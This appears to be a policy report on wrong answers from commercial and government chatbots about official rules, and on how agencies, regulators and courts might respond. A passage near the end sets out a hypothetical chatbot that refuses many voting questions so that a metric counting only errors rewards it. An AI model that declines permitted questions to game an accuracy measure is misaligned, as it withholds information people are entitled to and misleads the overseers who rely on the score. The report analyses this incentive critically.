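GPT-5.2 had the best median score of these five models, but its scores varied so much that up to 14% of its answers could have scored zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower median score but gave far fewer very bad answers.

Very bad answers matter more here than the average score. One chatbot might leave out 10% of the detail every time, while another answers nine people perfectly and gives the tenth a rule that doesn't exist. Both could average 0.9, but the person given the false rule may lose money. The Open Data Institute singled out an answer in which a model misstated who can get Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died. Someone who believed that answer might never apply, and the benefits office would have no record of the missing claim.

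The models almost never declined to answer. The program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate is clearly above that error rate. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers to imitate, six models made fewer claims, and five of those became less accurate. The Open Data Institute concludes that making models say less sometimes makes them less accurate, but the scores of three of the five fell by little more than 0.01.

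The automatic marking also raises doubts. Claude's median score of 0.92 is possible only if the official answer supported at least 86% of the claims. Official answers averaged about 80 words, which seems too few to support so many separate claims. The answers may have been repetitive, or the small Llama model that marked them may have accepted claims too readily, although the researchers' checks found only minor disagreements between the model and human markers.

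Newer versions have replaced the commercial models in the test, and most people now use chatbots that can search the web, so the scores are a poor guide to today's products. The questions remain useful because any agency can run them again after updating the answers to match changes in the rules.

An agency that writes its own chatbot test needs more questions than it might expect. If a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer 2% of the time, an agency that asks 30 questions has a 55% chance of seeing no seriously wrong answers. It would need to ask about 150 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

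### Publishing pages that models can use

An earlier ODI project, *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider* (2024), tested how much models depend on official websites by comparing ordinary models with versions that had "forgotten" the sites' content. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Governments as data providers for AI*, hallucinations increased without that content, and niche questions depended on it most. The models mostly failed to recall figures from data.gov.uk, the government's collection of datasets. Publishing a spreadsheet may therefore do little for a chatbot that answers without looking up the data.

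Some officials think agencies should focus less on chatbots and more on their own pages. Leary (2025), in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, describes chatbots as another channel for the department's information and recommends organising each page around a question people ask. Visits to GOV.UK from ChatGPT rose by 346% between January and September 2025. The charity fee case supports this view, since the government itself had left the wrong figure online. But good pages aren't enough, because the models in the ODI's test misstated some rules that GOV.UK states correctly.

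DBT first looked for pages that were meant to give current information but had no owner, had not been updated in five years, and had fewer than 11 views in that time. It found 150. Officials considered adding a warning banner to them, but people in earlier research had skipped over such banners, and a chatbot might still have used the text. They decided instead to redirect visitors elsewhere, in some cases to a copy at the National Archives. A reader asked in a comment below the article whether AI companies' software could still collect the archived copies, and nobody replied. If it can, chatbots may still repeat some outdated fees.

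The 150 pages are about 0.02% of the more than 700,000 on GOV.UK. DBT is testing a plan to review each page about regulations at least every six months. Chatbots also take outdated figures from old press releases, which were correct when the government issued them.

Evidence that this work changes chatbots' answers is thin. Di Tunno describes one comparison in which Copilot first answered that every holiday home being let out must have an energy rating of E or higher. After DBT published a new page, Copilot answered more accurately that the requirement depends on several factors. This is encouraging, but Copilot could have changed for other reasons, and its answers may vary between attempts. The department is buying software to track its pages in AI answers. It could learn more by revising a random half of its outdated pages first and comparing chatbots' answers about the two halves.

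Other projects prepare data instead of web pages. The Government Digital Service (GDS) published *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* in January 2026, with an action plan and a checklist for agencies. GDS also worked with the National Archives on legislation and court judgments, and found that their high quality made them nearly ready for AI already, according to Digital Watch's *UK project tests how legal data can support AI use in government*. Neither project tested whether this preparation improves chatbots' answers.

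### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

A government that runs its own chatbot can control which pages the chatbot uses. GOV.UK Chat officially launched in the government's app on 14 May 2026, almost three years after its first prototype. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, and they could choose whether to turn the chatbot on, as Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

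The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how it works. Before anyone asks a question, software removes documents likely to contain personal information and splits the remaining pages at their headings. In the version that DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* describes, from October 2025, this left about 100,000 pages in 700,000 passages. When a parent asks about free childcare, for example, the system does the following:

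1. A model decides whether this is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. If the question is unclear, the chatbot asks what the parent means.
2. The software finds passages with a similar meaning and moves authoritative and current documents up the list.
3. Anthropic's Claude writes an answer from those passages and links to the pages.
4. A second check blocks answers that break the rules, such as those that give personal advice.

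The software updates its collection whenever officials publish or change a page, so correcting a wrong page also corrects the chatbot's source. But GDS doesn't make fixes for individual questions, because every change has to work across the whole of GOV.UK. If the model produces a wrong answer from a correct page, the error can continue until a general improvement removes it.

In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service's chatbot, 10,777 people asked about 26,500 questions. The agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, partly because the underlying models improved. Experts and automated tools assess the answers. The agency also says its chatbot scores higher on government questions than popular commercial chatbots, but gives no figures for the commercial ones.

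### What the other 10% contains

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a faulty one and 12 get none.

GDS explains that faulty answers often cover only part of the question. An incomplete answer can have the same result as a false one. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, asked the GOV.UK chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back a winter heating payment. The group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the answer began with a confident no. The rule depends on total income, so a person with other income could pass the £35,000 limit. The suggestion to check this came later in the answer, where a hurried reader might miss it.

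In another answer, the chatbot wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. It can, because the tax office generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. But the chatbot correctly answered a question about bank interest and tax returns, and added useful detail. The group found lower accuracy on tax than GDS's overall 90%, but asked far fewer questions than GDS did. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot's sources don't include the tax office's detailed internal manuals, which may be one reason for the lower accuracy.

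As in the orthodontic study, a single rate can't show how many of the faulty answers could do real harm. For each subject, GDS could publish the number of answers that would lead a user to miss a deadline, lose a benefit or owe tax.

People may also check an official chatbot less carefully. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in an early trial dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. The app now links to the source pages and tells new users to double-check answers, but people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment hardly ever opened a chatbot's links.

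GOV.UK Chat is not a fully independent check on a commercial chatbot. The Government Digital Service's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) states that GOV.UK Chat uses the same language model as Claude. Someone who doubts an answer from Claude and asks GOV.UK Chat gets an answer based on official sources, but both products could misread the same rule in the same way.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot for business owners in the autumn of 2023. Reporters tested it in 2024 and found that it advised people to break the law. It told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, a practice the city banned in 2020. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

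New York City kept its malfunctioning chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence it’s encouraging illegal behavior* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the head of the small business department, had said in a panel discussion that government couldn't afford to "lose that kind of trust even one time". Officials improved some answers, apparently restricted the range of questions, and warned users not to treat the answers as legal advice. The chatbot was meant to explain the city's rules, so this warning left little reason to use it.

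Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called New York City's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The models of 2023 were much weaker, so the comparison with GOV.UK Chat is partly unfair to New York. But GDS also ran pilots and measured accuracy before opening the service to everyone, whereas in New York reporters documented the errors after the public had started using the chatbot. New York has since passed a law creating an office to assess the city's algorithms and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026, but there was no sign of it in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

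### False ballot deadlines

Agencies also have to deal with errors in chatbots they don't run. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok was giving false information about whether another candidate could replace him. It said the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan and Pennsylvania, but none of the nine deadlines had passed.

Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but people captured the answer and reposted it on several social networks, where it reached millions. Grok kept giving the answer until 31 July. On 5 August, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Elon Musk, asking X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). ChatGPT already did this.

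X then added a notice above Grok's election answers that directed people to Vote.gov, a federal site. Fernando (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation* that the officials welcomed the change. The letter probably helped bring about the notice, but it can't have caused the correction, which came five days before the letter.

A standing notice works even for errors nobody has found yet. But it leaves the false answer in place below it, and users can crop the notice out of a screenshot. The people who had already seen the reposts in July wouldn't have seen the notice unless they asked Grok about the election themselves.

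### Warnings that change by the hour

Ten days is too long in an emergency. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Grok repeatedly told people that Hawaii's warning was over when it was still in force, and users reported similar problems with Google's AI Overviews (The Star, *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, 2025). Grok replied to one complaint, "We'll improve accuracy" (Slashdot, *AI Tools Gave False Information About Tsunami Advisories*, 2025). Meanwhile, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views (Beaty, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, 2025). The danger passed without major damage.

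A false cancellation is especially dangerous because it could send people back to the shore. The official messages that evening contained details that could help a chatbot judge whether they were current. The National Tsunami Warning Center (2025) numbered its messages, listed the coasts they covered, promised an update within an hour and referred people elsewhere in the Pacific to a second centre. Dividing alerts by region may confuse a chatbot, since a message ending an alert on one coast doesn't apply to another, but nobody has shown that this misled Grok.

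An agency can make such messages clearer by putting the place, time and expiry in the same sentence as the warning, but it can't make a chatbot fetch the latest version. For warnings that change hourly, a chatbot that only links to the official page is safer than one that summarises it.

### Answers an agency can't see

Most chatbot answers are private, unlike the Grok replies that the Metropolitan Police and the election officials disputed. An agency usually can't tell whether a wrong answer exists, how many people received it or who they are.

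An agency that learns of an error still has to address its correction to everybody. Suppose 3,000 people in a town of a million got the same false answer about a vaccination clinic, and a council notice reaches 5% of residents. If the misled people are as likely as anyone else to see it, 150 of them will. The other 49,850 readers will read about a mistake they had never heard of, and some may remember only the false version.

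The chatbot's company could send a correction to just those 3,000 people, because it has the conversations. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether it must. An agency could do this only with its own chatbot. GDS stored questions and answers from its pilot for 12 months, and users sign in with an account, so it might be able to notify people who received a wrong answer. But it would have to link people's names to questions about their benefits or immigration status, which could discourage them from asking.

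Helplines offer a cheaper way to find errors that chatbots make in private conversations. Leary mentions that some businesses now ask the department's trade advisers to check AI summaries. If staff recorded each wrong answer that callers mentioned and which chatbot gave it, an agency could find recurring errors without seeing anyone's chat history. It would still miss errors that people believed and never called about.

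### Cost, trust and official mistakes

Cost is a serious obstacle for a small agency but less so for a national one. Canada's tax agency spent C$18 million on a chatbot called Charlie, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). People have asked it over 18 million questions, so each has cost about C$1. Phone lines are expensive too. A telephone contract that the agency shares with two other government bodies had reached C$190 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information* (2025).

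The Canadian money paid for a chatbot, Charlie, that gave poor answers. When auditors asked it six tax questions, it got two right, while publicly available AI tools got five right, according to openparliament.ca. Six questions are too few for a reliable rate, and Charlie used fixed scripts, not a language model, according to CFJC Today (2025). A newer version that uses generative AI reached about 90% in the agency's own tests, according to the AI Incident Database. Still, the auditors' result shows that an official chatbot can be worse than the commercial ones it is meant to improve on. For a council with a small budget, removing outdated pages is probably a better first step than building a chatbot.

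Smaller agencies may also lack the expertise to judge these systems. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption in Public Health*, held discussions with ten public health professionals and ten people who had looked for health information. One public health director doubted that he or she would "know enough to ask the right questions" about the technology.

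Some people won't use an official chatbot because they distrust the government. Information from good official pages can still reach them through the commercial chatbots they use. But a link to a health department may make an answer less convincing to someone who doubts the department's advice on vaccines. Agencies may therefore need doctors or community groups to publish the same facts independently.

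The hardest objection to answer is that governments make mistakes. The wrong charity fee was an official error that Google's software copied. If a page with such an error gets into GOV.UK Chat's sources, that chatbot and several commercial ones could all give the same wrong fee, and a careful person who compared them would find that they agreed.

Human staff also make mistakes. Canadian auditors found that the tax agency's call centres answered only 17% of individual tax questions accurately, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). Callers who reach different staff may hear different answers and notice a problem, while a chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer. However, officials can correct a web page in minutes once someone reports an error, while retraining a call centre takes months.

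Agencies shouldn't present a chatbot as official and leave users to bear all the risk of its errors. The Canada Revenue Agency's page *CRA's online chat services* warns users of Canada's new assistant, "Use this information at your own risk". A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer may still owe the tax and a penalty. An agency could instead promise not to penalise people who saved its chatbot's answer and acted on it in good faith. The agency would then lose money when the chatbot was wrong, so it would have a direct reason to find the errors first.

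## What can regulators and courts require of AI companies?

Only the company behind a chatbot can change how it answers, count the people who got the same false answer, or contact them. A public agency can ask for this help, as five American election officials did with Grok, and regulators and courts can sometimes require it.

### Search-engine rules for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. The tier is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, as Vermeulen and Lemoine report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

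ChatGPT was the first chatbot placed in this tier. The Commission classed it as a "very large online search engine", the category that already included Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer users' questions.

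The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The company will have four main duties:

- It must assess the "systemic risks" of its service each year.
- It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them.
- It must submit to independent audits.
- It must give outside researchers access to data.

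OpenAI must also publish its risk assessments and audit reports, and assess any new feature likely to affect the risks before launching it.

Giving researchers access to OpenAI's data could fill some of the largest gaps in the evidence. Approved researchers will be able to request unpublished data if they need it to study systemic risks or the company's efforts to reduce them. For example, they could ask how many people received the same wrong voting deadline, or how often users opened the links beneath an answer. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which is of little use because most conversations are private. OpenAI's records also don't include what users later tell other people in person.

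It is unclear how far these duties apply to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. They argue that the law should treat answers the same with or without a search, because people use both to find information. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the question open, but suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway. Limiting the duties to answers based on a search would have odd results. If ChatGPT gave two voters the same wrong deadline, the law might apply to one answer and not the other, and the voters might not know which.

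### When is an honest mistake a systemic risk?

Under the DSA, a company's duty to assess risks covers those that come from how a service is designed, works or is used, even if nobody meant to deceive. The law doesn't ban false answers. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, describes systemic risks including the large-scale spread of incorrect dates for elections and voter registration. Its section on public health explicitly includes unintentional misinformation.

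The Board also explains that these risks concern the design and large-scale use of a service, not individual pieces of content. One wrong answer about a clinic's opening hours is therefore not a systemic risk, but a fault that gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline probably is. The Board's report isn't legal guidance, and it covers a period before ChatGPT joined the tier, so the Commission could still interpret systemic risk differently.

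The DSA lists the subjects that a risk assessment must cover, and some errors fit the list much better than others.

| Recurring false answer | Closest category in the DSA |
|---|---|
| A voter registration deadline that is too late | Electoral processes |
| A wrong dose of a children's medicine | Public health |
| A false all-clear during a tsunami warning | Public security |
| A crime that a real person didn't commit | Fundamental rights |
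| An outdated fee for registering a company | Weak fit: consumer protection, as part of fundamental rights |

Local errors are easy to overlook because each affects few people. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for 2,000 clinics, and 30 people ask about each one, it misleads 60,000 people. A company would find these errors by testing a random sample of local questions, but would miss them if it searched only for widely repeated false claims.

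The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) named hallucinations as a risk to voters. The guidelines recommend that companies base election answers on official sources where possible, make sure that references don't misrepresent their sources, warn users about errors, and set and monitor measures of factual accuracy. These recommendations apply only "to the extent this is technically feasible", and a company can choose other measures if they work.

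Companies had not solved the problem by early 2026. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that works on elections, told the Board that several chatbots had answered basic questions with false information about candidates and voting rules. None consistently referred users to official election authorities.

### Slow enforcement

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). That is a serious threat, but investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027, it would probably decide between July 2028 and January 2029. OpenAI would probably have replaced the model by then, although the decision could still change how the company tests later models.

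The Commission has little experience of enforcing these duties. It fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, but its first decision on a poor risk assessment, against the online marketplace Temu, came on 28 May 2026. That case concerned illegal products, which are easier to identify than an unacceptable number of wrong answers from a chatbot.

Verfassungsblog also raises a concern that the Commission is both a political body and the only enforcer of these rules for the largest services. The United States opposes enforcement against its companies and has threatened retaliation. The Commission might therefore enforce the rules less strictly against an American company to protect trade, or a company might claim that a justified fine was political. An independent enforcement agency would reduce both problems.

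The threshold also leaves gaps. A chatbot offered as a separate service with 40 million EU users could make the same mistakes as ChatGPT without having to assess them. Grok's public replies on X and Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, appear on services in the strictest tier, which already have these duties. The threshold spares small companies a large expense. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for a single large platform's compliance costs, though the figures come from different organisations and may not count the same things.

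### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates models and AI systems themselves, whatever the size of their audience. It is taking effect in stages. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the rules that the EU began to enforce in August:

- Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- AI-generated images, videos and audio need clear labels and marks that software can read.
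- Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training material.
- Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

None of these rules requires an ordinary chatbot answer to be true. Nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT already knows that it is AI, so the first rule is more useful to people who might mistake a company's chatbot for an employee. Training summaries could help researchers look for a feedback loop, but they are unlikely to reveal whether a developer used a particular false page.

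The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a public benefit. These systems must be accurate enough for their purpose. But an amending law postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A general chatbot that explains a benefit to someone wouldn't normally count as high-risk, even though a wrong answer could stop that person from applying.

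Of the two laws, the DSA is therefore more useful against honest errors. Lena-Maria Boswald, of the German think tank Interface, made a similar point before the Commission's decision, saying that OpenAI already had risk duties under the AI Act but that the DSA could widen them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

### Warnings and advertising claims

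Regulators can also use consumer law, which requires companies to be honest about what they sell. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek, alleging that it didn't warn users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and in January 2026 the authority announced that it had made the promises binding and closed the case.

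The Italian case established a practical minimum for informing users about errors. A company can meet such a requirement without reducing the number of errors.

Warnings seem to help only in some cases. Doubt expressed within an answer can make people rely on it less, but readers often skip banners, and warnings about bias can make accurate arguments less persuasive too.

A standing warning looks the same under a true answer and a false one, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose five of a chatbot's 100 answers are false and a user has time to check ten. If all 100 carry the same warning, she has to pick at random and will find, on average, one false answer in every two attempts. If the chatbot instead flags ten answers as doubtful, including four of the false ones, she can check those ten and find all four. A regulator could therefore do more good by asking companies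 to test whether their chatbots express doubt about the answers most likely to be false than by asking for a larger warning.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It used this power in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC said tests on general writing had found it only 53% accurate. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support.

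The same principle could apply to the hallucination rates that AI companies publish. OpenAI, for example, twice changed the rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra without describing the test in detail. If a company uses such a rate to sell its chatbot, a consumer regulator could ask for the evidence. On its own, however, this rule might encourage companies to publish no rate at all, because they would then have no claim to defend.

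In 2023, the FTC also demanded records from OpenAI on false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. Its wider inquiry in September 2025 covered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but dealt mainly with the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Such inquiries may barely address accuracy, because a chatbot can endanger a lonely teenager without stating anything false.

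### Suing over a false answer

Courts can award damages or order a company to stop repeating a falsehood, but only if somebody brings a case. A person or business defamed by a chatbot has the clearest claim.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation that he had embezzled money from a gun rights group. A journalist had received the answer while researching a real lawsuit. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, quickly established that the accusation was false, and never published it. The court found that a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had caused any harm.

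The ruling gives companies a reason to display warnings whether or not users notice them. It helps a company less when people believed its false answer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said customers cancelled contracts because of the claim. If so, it could point to readers who believed the claim and to the money it lost.

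German courts have been willing in principle to hold companies responsible for false AI output. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. That month, a Frankfurt court heard a complaint by a group of doctors about an AI Overview describing an operation. The doctors lost because the court didn't consider the summary false when read as a whole. But the judges accepted that a false summary could break competition law if it unfairly diverted patients from doctors' own websites.

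European data protection law also gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb invoked this right in a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his children. Like defamation law, this right protects identifiable people.

Many of the errors in earlier sections aren't about a particular person. A false polling date or an outdated tax threshold, for example, doesn't damage anyone's reputation. A voter who stays at home because of a wrong date may never learn why they missed the election, and a court would struggle to set a monetary value on the lost vote. The town can't sue over the lower turnout either.

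Readers who suffer a measurable loss face other obstacles. In 1991, an American appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI company has a weaker defence in one respect, because its own product writes the text, whereas the publisher printed someone else's work. Air Canada's customer succeeded because the airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to someone buying a ticket. Asking ChatGPT about the same fares creates no such relationship with the airline.

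Small losses are also hard to recover through the courts. If a chatbot's error causes 3,000 people to miss a £40 refund each, the total loss is £120,000, but hardly anyone will go to court for £40. A regulator or consumer group could bring one case for all of them if the law allows it, but would first need the company's records to find out who received the wrong answer.

### Rules for models the government buys

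A government can also set conditions on the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate about facts and acknowledging uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality", which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

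The order applies to the government's own purchases, but developers usually sell versions of the same models to everyone. A change they make for one large customer may therefore also reach the public.

There is a good case for a rule of this kind. An official who relies on a slanted model may treat people unfairly without noticing. Developers influence the views a model expresses through their instructions and the guidelines they give to raters, and a customer can reasonably ask what these are. Hidden instructions are a real problem, as Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore certain sources showed. Under the order's second principle, a government supplier would have to remove or disclose such an instruction.

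Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 made the requirement more practical. Agencies are to obtain documents describing the model and its permitted uses, and users need a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for both without deciding which political opinions are correct.

Critics object that the order is itself partisan. It presents diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and uses it as the main example of bias, but names no comparable idea from the right. A developer that wants to keep its contracts might therefore make a model more cautious about racial discrimination than about other subjects, and consider this neutral. A later president could use examples from the right instead and push models in the opposite direction.

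The order also doesn't specify which of the competing definitions of neutrality a model should meet. If officials judge a model's answers privately, the supplier's safest choice is to guess which answers they want. The government could reduce the opportunity for political pressure by publishing the test questions and scoring rules, and by also asking each question with its political direction reversed.

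### The danger of officials deciding what is true

All these measures face the objection that someone must decide which answers are false before the government can punish them, and that person may be mistaken or want to protect the government. For example, the Department for Business and Trade had the wrong fee on its own website, so a chatbot that gave the correct fee would have contradicted the department.

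The US Constitution makes broad rules especially difficult. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses free speech protection just because it is false. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) summarises a 2023 discussion among 27 academics and digital rights advocates. The participants expected similar trouble for any law dictating how AI companies identify misinformation or which sources they trust. They generally preferred rules for particular uses to a broad duty to be truthful.

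Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. But a law that controlled political answers would be vulnerable to legal challenge even if the model itself had no rights, because users have an interest in receiving information and developers make editorial choices when they train a model.

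Governments have more legal freedom when they set purchasing rules, because they can choose what they buy, but that freedom has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make groups adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. By the same reasoning, the government could probably specify how a model for its own staff should answer, but it would have a weaker legal case for requiring the supplier to change the public version too.

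Europe gives regulators more scope, though similar concerns arise there. *The perils of legally defining disinformation* (2021) explains that EU policy treats disinformation as harmful but not illegal, while some member states have made it illegal. *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation* describes an approach based mainly on procedures and risk management. A regulator can ask whether a company tested its chatbot and acted on the results, without dictating the chatbot's answers. The European Board for Digital Services adds that companies must respect people's right to receive information on politically sensitive topics.

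### Narrower duties

Procedural rules still give officials some power over what counts as correct, because a company can't measure accuracy without a list of correct answers. How much power depends on the question. A state sets its voter registration deadline by law, so anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with that law. The correct dose of a medicine depends on evidence, but regulators and manufacturers publish it and doctors can challenge it. Whether a president has started a trade war depends partly on how one defines a trade war, and no official should judge whether an answer to that question is correct.

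This is the best argument for limiting accuracy rules to fields such as voting procedures and medicines. Even in those fields, American law may treat honest errors differently from lies. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. A chatbot that gives a wrong deadline has no such intent, so lawmakers would need to base a rule on something else, such as the company's failure to fix an error after an election office reported it.

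Disclosure requirements are safer, but courts can block them too. American courts usually let governments require factual statements about a product. Yet in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as disinformation. A requirement to publish a chatbot's error rate on registration deadlines would be easier to defend than one to explain the company's views on misinformation. An independent body could also do the testing, as Full Fact proposed when it called for a public benchmark.

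A regulator would have to measure refusals as well as errors. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions about voting:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 84 | 36 |
| Chatbot B | 60 | 2 | 38 | 58 | 42 |

If the regulator counted only errors, chatbot B would look better, and the easiest way to comply would be to refuse more questions. Chatbot A scores higher under the first scoring rule, and B scores higher under the second. The second rule makes sense for deadlines, where a false answer may keep someone from voting. The first is probably enough for the opening hours of a polling station's car park. The regulator should publish the penalty it chooses, because the number reflects a judgement about harm as well as facts about the chatbot.

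Complaints could help developers find errors that tests miss. Participants in Friedl and Nicholas's discussion suggested that users should be able to report bad answers. But a person who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. A reporting channel for election offices, clinics and tax advisers would probably work better, since these groups know the correct answers and hear from people who have been misled.

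Under a duty to correct, a company that accepts that its chatbot repeatedly gave a wrong deadline could have to notify the users who received it, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty model. The notice would reach people after the damage had begun. If the rule applied only to errors the company itself had confirmed, no official would need to write the correction. The company would have to search old conversations to find the affected users, which raises privacy concerns, and it would miss anyone who had deleted the conversation or heard the claim from a friend.

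Such a rule could also discourage companies from looking for mistakes, because each one they confirmed would create an obligation. Lawmakers could counter this by also requiring independent tests and setting a deadline for companies to answer reports from election offices.
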